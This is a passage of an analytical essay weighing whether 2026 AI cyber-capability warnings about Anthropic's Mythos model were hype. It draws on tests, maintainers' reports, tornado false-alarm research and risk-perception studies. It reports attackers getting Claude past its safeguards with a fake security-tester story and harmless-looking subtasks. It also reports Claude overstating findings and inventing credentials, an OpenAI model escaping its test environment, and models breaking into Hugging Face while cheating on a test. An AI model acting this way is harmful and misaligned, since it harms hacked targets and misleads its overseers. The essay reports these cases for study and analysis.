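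This became the standard example of a false alarm because OpenAI warned that its program could be dangerous, newspapers repeated the warning without its caveats, and then the program came out and nothing much happened. OpenAI's claim was more cautious than the coverage, and the harms it listed did arrive several years later, with much better models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) devotes about forty pages to attempts to use Claude for influence operations, and also describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud people.

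Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both helped write the 2019 GPT-2 announcement. In 2024 Clark, by then a co-founder of Anthropic, recalled it with a finance saying about how hard it is to time a market even when you have the right idea. Someone who remembered 2019 could reasonably feel in April 2026 that the same people were making the same announcement again.

### The espionage report of November 2025

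On 13 November 2025, five months before Mythos, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group went after roughly 30 targets and broke into a handful. The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude searched the networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

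Security researchers wanted to know how they could check this. A report on an attack usually lists indicators of compromise, traces such as the attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* pointed out that Anthropic had included none, so defenders could not tell whether they had been victims too. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there’s nothing in the report," the British researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote, in a post quoted in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cyber security agency, credited Anthropic for going public but said nobody knew which tasks AI had really speeded up or how often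 people had to step in.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, answered that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That may have protected many possible victims, but the wider public still had only the company's word. A full public account was possible in principle. The Stack noted that only a month earlier, the security firm Volexity had published technical indicators with its report on another suspected Chinese group using language models.

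Klein also told CyberScoop that people had built the software framework that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation. A person had to review Claude's list of possible targets before the next stage could begin. The figure of 80 to 90% therefore describes the attack once the framework was running and leaves out much of the skilled labour. Klein still found the case alarming because the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

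Some details of the report are poor advertising for Claude. Anthropic said that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. But the day after publishing the report, Anthropic corrected its online summary, which had said the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Overstating the speed by that much gave people who already thought the report was hype another reason to think so.

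The Stack also revived an older example. In a 2024 post, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, said the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan looked at the demonstration and found that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix. Clinton then explained that the post was for a broad audience of non-experts.

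Later evidence supports the trend the espionage report described more than its boldest wording. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) saw attackers moving from early experiments with AI to industrial-scale use. SiliconANGLE reported that by September, Google's analysts had found people less and less involved in such attacks but had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Anthropic's own reporting seems to have improved. Maier (2026) writes in *AI in the Crosshairs* that the company's September 2026 misuse report includes indicators of compromise for each case, which the critics had asked for ten months earlier.

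Google also sells AI and meets the same suspicion. When it published an earlier threat report in February, the security executive Ilia Kolochenko told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the report looked like "a poorly orchestrated PR of Google’s AI technology".

### Danger as a selling point

Some critics argue that danger itself helps to sell AI. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised power but predicts terrible results. Such critics agree with boosters that the product will transform the world, and neither group asks whether it works that well. Vinsel was mainly criticising academics and journalists, but a Vice podcast with Vinsel extended the idea to people who warn that technologies such as AI could ruin everyone while "selling something" themselves.

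Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the commercial argument most directly. AI has absorbed enormous sums and is deeply unpopular, so its makers have to persuade people that it is powerful enough to be worth having. Customers who believe that AI could end civilisation will readily believe that it can do routine tasks such as answering email. Serazio thinks such warnings help sell the product even when the speaker is sincere and doesn't intend them to.

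The science writer Philip Ball reached a similar view after Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) suggested that alarmism might become "a kind of salesmanship". His larger complaint is that such stories draw attention away from fraud and deepfakes, and make an AI system sound like a force of nature when a company built it and failed to secure it. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball also criticizes interviewers for mostly assuming that the people who make the technology must know best.

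This argument fits warnings about hacking better than warnings about extinction. Banks and software makers pay people to find flaws in software, so when Anthropic said that Mythos was frighteningly good at it, the company was also describing a product. A warning about extinction doesn't describe anything customers want to buy, so it helps sales only if people take the danger as a sign that the AI is powerful in general.

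Warnings also carry commercial risks, because they give politicians a reason to regulate the company and the public a reason to dislike it. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs ran an article titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*. Makers of cars and medicines don't usually advertise their products by emphasizing that they could kill people.

Critics reply that large companies may want regulation. The venture capital firm a16z compares the debate to Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers profited from the ban. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the same accusation about the espionage report, saying that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Strict rules can hurt small competitors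 more than large ones, but this depends on the rule. A costly licence might protect Anthropic, while a law that let officials block its next model would not. a16z also invests in AI companies, and Meta had given away its own models, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's statements because of its interests should discount a16z's and LeCun's too.

Warnings from employees who resign are harder to explain as advertising, because these employees give up a salary and have nothing to sell afterwards. Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Ball believes it was sincere. A former employee may still hold shares in the company, and a resignation can bring fame. But leaving usually costs the person more than it brings in, which makes it a better costly signal than withholding a model that the company means to sell later.

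Ball replies that a sincere person still needs evidence. Resigning shows that people mean what they say, but it does not explain how they reached their conclusions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to a publicly reported incident in which an OpenAI model had got out of its test environment. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Ball could not see where the number came from.

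A motive is a reason to give a claim less weight and to check it, but it does not make the claim false. A plumber who would like to sell a new boiler may still be right that the old one is about to fail. Simon Willison could check the OpenBSD flaw because its patch was public. Outsiders could not check most of the flaws that Anthropic counted in April, so the company's motive mattered much more in judging those.

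### Whether false alarms wear people out

Many people worry that if AI companies keep raising the alarm and nothing seems to happen, nobody will listen when the danger is real. This declining response to repeated warnings is called warning fatigue. Serazio draws on this fatigue by describing a frightening new model and leading researchers calling for a halt, then revealing that this all happened in March 2023.

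Weather researchers have studied for decades whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because about three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States end without a tornado. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This is good evidence that false alarms can lead to more deaths, although casualty figures cannot show whether people had stopped taking shelter.

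Surveys of how people responded to tornado warnings give mixed evidence that false alarms discourage action. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's impressions of the false-alarm rate bore little relation to the real rate and did not predict what they did. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found no link between a county's real false-alarm rate and taking shelter. People who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

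Research on hurricane evacuations is also somewhat reassuring. In the summer of 1996, officials ordered people to leave parts of the South Carolina coast before Hurricane Bertha and again before Hurricane Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed residents for *Crying Wolf* (1998) and found that the first false alarm had done little to change whether people left the second time.

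*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, helps explain why the results differ. In their experiment, people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while moderate changes in the rate made little difference. People followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast also gave the probability of frost.

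These studies suggest that audiences tolerate a fair number of false alarms, up to a limit. The findings don't transfer neatly to AI, because people know the same day whether a tornado came, but they still argue about whether the GPT-2 warning was false or early. Tornado warnings also come from a public weather service that has nothing to sell. That might make people more forgiving of its mistakes than of a company's, but none of these studies tested this.

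Some people who believe the AI warnings think public goodwill is limited. Visible AI failures increase it by making worried people look sensible, while each unwelcome warning reduces it. The loss is greater if the warning seems to serve the company's interests, and greater still if the evidence is thin. On this view, the Mythos announcement needlessly reduced the goodwill that others will need when the next dangerous ability appears, even if every word of it was true. They think Anthropic could have preserved some of that goodwill by letting outside testers speak first and openly admitting its conflict of interest.

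Others in the same circles reply that people who want to disbelieve a warning will find a reason to, whoever gives it, and that the general public was never the main audience. Software makers, banks and governments had to act in April, and many of them did. Safety regulators in other industries want companies to report possible defects while the evidence is still weak. A company that protects its reputation by waiting for proof may not report a defect until someone has been hurt.

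## What later evidence showed, and why the absence of disaster settles little

By the summer of 2026, outsiders had tested Mythos, and maintainers of well-known programs had worked through its reports of flaws. Their evidence strongly supports Anthropic's claims about writing exploits but is more mixed on finding flaws. Evidence of harm took longer to arrive and is harder to interpret.

### What outside tests measured

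The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025.

Each of these challenges tests one skill, whereas a real break-in links dozens of steps across many machines. To test a whole break-in, AISI used the simulated company network that Mythos took over completely in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do the same. Across all ten attempts, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the testers' limit on how much text it could process, so an attacker willing to pay for more might get further.

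The network was an easy target because it had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say how the model would do against a good security team.

Some of the early disagreement arose because people had tested different versions of Mythos. Epoch AI found that an early version was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the version Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger. The April version also completed the institute's simulation of industrial equipment in three of ten attempts, which Mythos had failed to do in the first round of tests.

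Epoch AI measured the size of the jump by combining about fifteen sets of test tasks, most of them about writing exploits, into one index and plotting the models' scores over time. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is three to 13 months, so Mythos was almost certainly ahead, though the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

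The gap was widest on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. Mythos gained full control with 16 to 18 of them and GPT-5.5 with one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with their owners' permission. Mythos also cost much more to run.

Seven months is a large jump for a single model, but at the earlier pace of progress, a model as good as Mythos would still have appeared by about November 2026. Withholding one model could give defenders some extra months, but not much more.

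### Why a surge in recorded flaws proves less

The best models already scored near the maximum on existing tests of finding software flaws, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws that 21 large software organisations had published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI (2026) later counted around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before Mythos.

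These figures depend on how much was spent on searching as well as on how good the models were, so they don't prove a leap in ability. The number of flaws found is roughly the amount spent multiplied by the flaws found per dollar. Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in credits for searching, and OpenAI had started a similar programme called Daybreak. A fivefold rise in CVEs could come from five times the spending on a model no better than the last one, or from two and a half times the spending on a model twice as good.

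A fair test would give the old and new models the same budget and the same code. The security company XBOW came fairly close to this. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that XBOW found Mythos substantially better than earlier models at spotting likely flaws, especially from source code, but thought the cheaper GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most purposes. Epoch AI suspects that the practical gain is mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That would still be valuable, because checking reports takes up much of maintainers' time.

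### Whether small models could find the same flaws

The experiment sceptics cited most in April was by Stanislav Fort, who founded AISLE. He showed eight small models the faulty FreeBSD code, and all eight spotted the flaw. Fort notes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that one of them cost only 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder. One of the eight models identified it fully and another partly, while a third classified the code as secure. The question also included a hint to consider what happens when a counter passes its maximum and wraps around, which is where the mistake lay.

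Fort then followed a reader's suggestion and showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. False alarms at that rate make a tool almost useless for searching whole programs. If one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, a model that catches every real flaw and raises a false alarm on two thirds of the sound functions will report about 667 flaws per 1,000 functions, and only one will be real. The false alarm rate on ordinary code may be lower, since repaired code looks more like faulty code than most code does, but somebody still has to check the reports.

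Semgrep, a company that makes code-scanning tools, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to Anthropic's. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, it gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and told them to find vulnerabilities. None found either one. Most attempts failed even when the researchers pointed to the right function. The contrast with Fort's eight out of eight suggests that his explanations and hints helped the models a great deal.

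Fort answers that a well-designed search system supplies that kind of help automatically, by narrowing down the code before a model looks at it. AISLE offers some support for this, saying that its own system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. The company sells this system, so it has an interest in the argument. Bruce Schneier, who relied on Fort's experiment when he called Mythos hype, advises the company, according to the penetration tester's essay. Still, an expert team with ordinary models can evidently find serious flaws, though the experiment does not show that an amateur with a cheap model could.

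It also provides little evidence about exploits, because Fort asked the models how an attack might work but did not have them build one. The FreeBSD flaw lets an attacker send only a small amount of data at a time, and Mythos got round this by splitting its attack into 15 separate requests. None of the small models suggested this, although several suggested other methods that Fort found plausible. Fort accepted that Mythos was almost certainly very capable and disputed only how exclusive its abilities were.

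The sceptics have other support on that narrower point. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, most people struggled with hacking challenges despite having help from 2025 AI models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, working through Claude Code (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The models solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The challenges were exercises rather than hidden flaws in real software, but both models were already on sale when Anthropic withheld Mythos.

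### What maintainers found

Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, expected a long list when someone ran Mythos on his code in May, but he received five findings marked as confirmed. Hours of checking showed that only one was a real vulnerability, of low severity, and Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had previously found a dozen or more vulnerabilities in curl.

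At Firefox, by contrast, developers fixed 423 security bugs in April, and Mythos had found 271 of them. That was more than they had fixed in the previous 15 months, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, but noted that the model had found no entirely new kind of flaw.

One explanation is that curl had few vulnerabilities left to find. Its developers have rewritten the average line more than four times, every major AI scanner has checked it, and it does far less than a browser. However, after Mythos had finished, Fort's company found six more vulnerabilities that Mythos had evidently missed, which weakens this explanation.

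The maintainer of radare2, a free tool for taking programs apart to see how they work, had also used AI before. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes fixing everything that OpenAI's Daybreak had found earlier in the year, then receiving 372 reports from Anthropic by email. Every report included a way to reproduce the bug, and pancake found no false alarms. The proposed repairs were weaker, often treating the symptom and leaving the same mistake in nearby code. Following up the reports led to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates, in a program of more than a million lines that one person maintains as a hobby.

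The three projects suggest that results depend heavily on the code. Large programs with few people to check them seem to benefit most, and most software is probably more like radare2 than curl. The quality of the reports also varied. By November, Stenberg had received 45 more reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity.

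### How many of the flaws anyone fixed

Seven months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck compared Anthropic's promises with its public ledger of findings. His analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is the best-known case against the project. Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 (0.6%) as fixed. Since September, it had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity could trace 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

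Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked these numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found them accurate but incomplete. The ledger covers only the free, open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. It leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find with Mythos in their own products and quietly repair. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 of the 37,966 findings to maintainers, so most had not reached anyone who could fix them. The dashboard counted 629 flaws that maintainers had repaired, whether or not they had replied to the report, which is about one in eight of those reported. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone but does not affect the arithmetic.

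Much of the delay comes from people having to check the findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, as of October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, which left the checking to them.

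In April, outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws. The ledger provides some evidence for it. By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them valid, or about 6,000. It is less clear how many were serious. Experts hired by Anthropic had mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings in April, but Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. If the maintainers' share held for all 6,000, around 3,000 would be serious. This estimate is rough because it combines two different samples and Anthropic counts duplicates as valid. It makes "thousands" believable by November, but doesn't show how many serious flaws Mythos had found when Anthropic made the claim.

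The two exploited CVEs are weak evidence either way. At the general exploitation rate of about 1.4%, attackers would have used six of Anthropic's flaws. But many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had less time to use them, and with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

### Attacks since April

The number of vulnerabilities recorded each year has more than doubled, from 48,150 in 2025 to 100,222 by mid-November 2026, while the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Attackers are therefore using about twice as many flaws, roughly 1,400 instead of 670, and defenders have twice as many urgent patches to install. People who think the danger is exaggerated find the steady share reassuring, even though the number of exploited flaws has grown. The damage has not necessarily doubled, because a criminal group with a fixed number of staff may just have more flaws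 to choose from.

The share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase between June, when Anthropic launched a model called Claude Fable 5 for general use, and September. This finding comes from *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, in which Edelman compared polls that Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos took in those months.

The June and September polls count against a huge wave of attacks on ordinary people, but they would miss a moderate rise. The *Epoch AI / Ipsos National AI Usage Survey* (2026), an earlier poll from March, had 2,021 respondents and a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. If the later polls were about as large, and 10% of adults reported an incident in June, the September figure would have to be nearly two points higher, or about five million more people, before anyone could be confident of a rise. The polls would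 also miss much of the damage to companies, whose customers may never learn of a break-in.

In late July OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a stronger unreleased model, had hacked a real company while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Epoch AI notes that the models linked at least three previously unknown flaws to break in. Nobody had built this target to be easy, so the break-in partly resolves the doubt about simulated networks. But it was an accident during testing and does not show that criminals could do the same. The *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) from Resilience, which insures businesses against cyberattacks, lists the break-in under the heading "Agentic attacks are here, but losses will lag."

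The autumn was less quiet. On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in AI-driven attacks since September. Attackers were using software that lets AI agents probe one system after another. According to the centre's account, quoted by Whitehouse (2026) in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, some organisations temporarily lost services, and attackers gained a foothold in others.

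Private firms reported different trends. Sygnia, which helps companies after a break-in, counted three times as many attacks in October as a year earlier, and turned away as many victims on 29 October alone as in the first six months of the year. EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026) adds that other firms' counts stayed close to last year's. A firm's caseload depends on who its customers are, and firms like Sygnia gain business from alarm, so the British agency's statement is better evidence.

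The autumn attacks do not fit either side's account very well. Attackers exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, using cheap open models or commercial ones accessed through illegal resellers. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, as those who gave the warnings expected. But the attackers did not need anything like Mythos, so withholding it could not have stopped them.

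### The preparedness paradox

No catastrophe on the scale that Thomas Friedman feared in April had happened by the end of November. This does not show that the warning was wrong, because a warning can lead people to prevent the harm. Successful prevention then removes the evidence that there was anything to prevent, a problem known as the preparedness paradox.

The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and repairing these programs. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the experts had frightened them for nothing.

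People still dispute whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. Sceptics point out that Italy and Russia did much less than the United States or Britain and had no disaster either. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old custom-written programs and received repaired software from the same international suppliers. Programmers had also seen systems fail when they set the clocks forward as a test. Some faults still got through, including one that made a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Much of the work was probably necessary and some of the money was probably wasted, but the lack of a disaster at New Year cannot show how much.

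The same reasoning applies to Mythos. Suppose someone thinks the danger is equally likely to be large or small. If it is small, the chance of a year without a disaster is 95%. If it is large, the chance depends on what defenders do. The table shows how far a year without a disaster should lower this person's belief in a large danger from the initial 50%.

| What defenders did | Chance of a quiet year if the danger is large | Belief in a large danger after a quiet year |
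|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 17% |
| Prevented some attacks | 50% | 34% |
| Prevented most attacks | 80% | 46% |

In the first row, the quiet year is strong evidence against the warning, but in the last row it is hardly evidence at all, because a quiet year was likely whether or not the warning was correct.

Anthropic would need separate evidence to claim the last row, in which defenders succeeded, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the prediction prevented the harm. The evidence is mixed. Firefox shipped 271 repairs within weeks, but maintainers had repaired only a small fraction of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's list, and patches do not help organisations that fail to install them. Restricting access to Mythos may have prevented more harm than the repairs did, and attackers may have needed time to learn. The middle row is probably closest to what happened, and a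 probability of one third is still substantial.

Some observations would tell more than the mere passing of time:

- Researchers could compare organisations that patched quickly with similar ones that did not. If the repairs kept attackers out, the slow organisations should have suffered many more break-ins. If the danger was small, both groups should have been left in peace.
- Investigators could record how often attackers used a flaw that nobody had yet published. The autumn attacks relied on known weaknesses. A rise in unknown ones would be much closer to what Anthropic warned about.
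- Insurance claims show financial losses that victims keep out of the news. Claims that stay flat for several years while AI-run attacks multiply would suggest that most of these attacks do little harm.
- At some point anyone will be able to download a model as capable as the Mythos of April. No company can then withhold it, so a quiet year after that date would count for much more than the quiet summer of 2026.

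AISI also plans to test models on simulated networks with active defenders, which would resolve the largest doubt about its April results. How people learn from uneventful experience is a separate question from what they should conclude from it.

### How much proof precaution needs

Banks and hospitals had none of these observations in April, when they had to decide whether to act. Taking precautions against a danger requires less proof than concluding that the danger is real.

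In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) makes this argument about AI in general. He holds that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so dangerous. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Doctors and judges may be equally unsure of the facts but act differently because the worst mistake is different for each.

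As a rule for spending money, a precaution is worth taking when

probability of the harm × loss × share of the loss that the precaution prevents > cost of the precaution

According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, a cyberattack can cost a single company hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a company would lose $200 million in such an attack, and could prevent half the loss by spending $2 million on staff to install patches faster. This is worth the cost if the probability of an attack is above 2%, since 2% of $100 million is $2 million. Replacing all its old equipment for $40 million would prevent 80% of the loss, but would be worth the cost only if the probability were above 25%.

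A sceptical manager who puts the probability at 4% and an alarmed one who puts it at 40% should therefore both hire the extra people, but they should disagree about replacing the equipment. Arguments over whether Mythos was hype mattered a lot for expensive measures like new equipment and hardly at all for faster patching.

Price also uses the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster to show what happens when managers put the burden of proof in the wrong place. The evening before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials openly scorned the warning, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's managers had estimated the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had estimated it at about 1 in 100.

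The obvious objection is that this rule can justify almost anything. If someone claims that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, the rule supports spending up to $1 million to prevent it. If the same person raises the claimed loss to $1,000 trillion without new evidence, the rule supports spending up to $1 billion. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger persuades a victim to hand over a wallet by promising an absurdly large reward.

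Price grants that the objection is reasonable and replies that people must rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. Price adds that the probabilities AI researchers give for disaster are far from tiny. This only partly answers the objection, because experts disagree, and anyone who thinks the alarming estimates are guesswork will not accept them in the calculation. The rule also leaves out the dangers of taking precautions, which a fair calculation has to include. Keeping Mythos from most of the world meant that many defenders could not use it, and patches installed in a hurry can stop a hospital's equipment from working.

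The objection is stronger against warnings of human extinction, which has no record of past losses, than against warnings about hacking. Companies know roughly what a break-in costs because many have had one. Faster patching also protects against ordinary criminals. A company that hurried to patch in April because of Mythos was probably better protected in the autumn, when attackers used much cheaper models to exploit publicly known weaknesses.

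## How people judge dangers that are unseen or delayed

People tend to judge a danger by how easily they can picture it, how frightening it feels and whether anything like it has happened to them or their friends. Few multiply its probability by the loss it would cause. Psychologists have studied these shortcuts since the 1970s, mostly with older dangers such as car crashes, nuclear power and disease. Researchers have replicated some of the famous results but failed to replicate others.

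### Ease of recall

People often judge how common something is by how quickly examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic in *Availability* (1973). In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of men's and women's names in which the names of one sex were more famous but slightly fewer. When asked which sex had more names, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the one with the more famous names. The shortcut usually works because common things are easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes the examples memorable.

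For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told one group of people that motor accidents killed about 50,000 Americans a year, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. The typical estimate was 688 for tornadoes, which killed about 90 people, and 769 for asthma, which killed nearly 1,900. People also thought that accidents killed about as many Americans as disease did, although disease killed 15 times as many. The researchers concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes of death and underestimate undramatic ones, and suggested that newspapers were partly to blame.

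That conclusion went into textbooks, but it has replicated poorly. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the American data together with two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic deaths far more than their share of coverage, but only the original American participants overestimated how common those deaths were. Across the three studies combined, the data were about seven times more likely if drama had no effect on people's estimates than if it had one. Pachur had helped run both later studies, but most of the other data sets Pachur found, which different researchers had collected, also showed no such error.

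The number of cases people could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances did predict their estimates. Availability may therefore be real but work mainly through people one knows. Many people know somebody who lost money to a fake bank email, but hardly anybody knows a person harmed by an attack on a water plant. If people judge software attacks by their own circle, they will have a fair idea of ordinary online fraud but almost no idea of the rarer attacks that Anthropic warned about in April.

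Estimating how many deaths a danger causes is different from worrying about it. Someone can know that sharks kill very few people and still be too afraid to swim in the sea.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues studied why some dangers feel worse than their death tolls suggest. Most of their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and the rest were the members' husbands. They rated 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills many people at once, and how well scientists understand it.

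The nine ratings overlapped so much that two underlying factors summarised most of them. The first, now usually called dread, is high for dangers that are catastrophic, deadly and frightening at a gut level. The second is unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk", which is high for dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood, and in later studies also for those that people cannot observe. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale.

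In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The same two factors appeared and accounted for 84% of the variation in the ratings. People's risk ranking of the 30 items had also changed little in 35 years. Both samples were small, but few findings in this field have lasted so well.

The table compares four dangers on the two factors and on how easy they are to imagine. Only the plane crash was among the 30 items, where it was listed as commercial aviation. The other rows are rough judgements based on the same definitions. Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock an organisation's computers until it pays them.

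| Danger | Dread | Unfamiliarity | Ease of imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | High: it can kill thousands, and nobody can stop it | Low: it is ancient, and the harm is immediate | High: collapsed buildings |
| Plane crash | High: 6 out of 7 for killing many people at once | Low: the harm is immediate and well understood | High: wreckage and a passenger list |
| Ransomware attack on a hospital | Medium: patients can die, but usually from delayed care | Medium: extortion is familiar, but the method is not | Medium: cancelled operations and blank screens |
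| Unexploited software flaw | Low, unless someone explains what could follow | High: it is invisible, delayed and often unknown even to experts | Low: a line of code |

The last two rows can describe the same danger at different times. A flaw in a hospital's software scores low on dread and imagery for years, then suddenly rises on both when criminals exploit it.

People can dread one danger more than another without thinking that it kills more. Commercial aviation ranked second of 30 items on dread, yet Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave it a risk score of 34, compared with 50 for motor vehicles, on a scale where the safest activity scored 10.

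### Why an unfamiliar danger can fail to frighten

Many people were unconcerned by the Mythos warning, although the usual reading of research on risk perception is that AI that breaks into computers should frighten them. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, explains that people are more afraid of a risk that is hard to understand, and more afraid still if it is invisible. An AI-built exploit is hard to understand, invisible and new, and people cannot choose whether their hospital's software contains a flaw. Unfamiliarity alone therefore cannot explain the scepticism.

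Among the 30 items in the 2013 data, people rated those with higher dread scores as riskier, but those with higher unfamiliarity scores as less risky. The two effects were about equally strong. Handguns, smoking and firefighting, whose dangers are well known, ranked near the top for risk. Food colouring was among the least understood items and also among those people thought safest.

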